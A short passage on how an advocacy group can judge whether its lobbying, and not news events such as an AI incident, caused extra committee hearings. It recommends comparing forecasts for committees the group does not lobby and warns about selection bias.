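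But committees react to the same news, so their decisions are not independent. A major AI incident could produce five hearings without any lobbying. The group should also get forecasts for similar committees that it doesn't plan to lobby. If those committees also hold many more hearings than expected, the news is the likelier cause. If only the lobbied committees do, the group has better evidence of its influence. Even then, it may have picked committees that were already about to act for reasons the forecasters didn't know.
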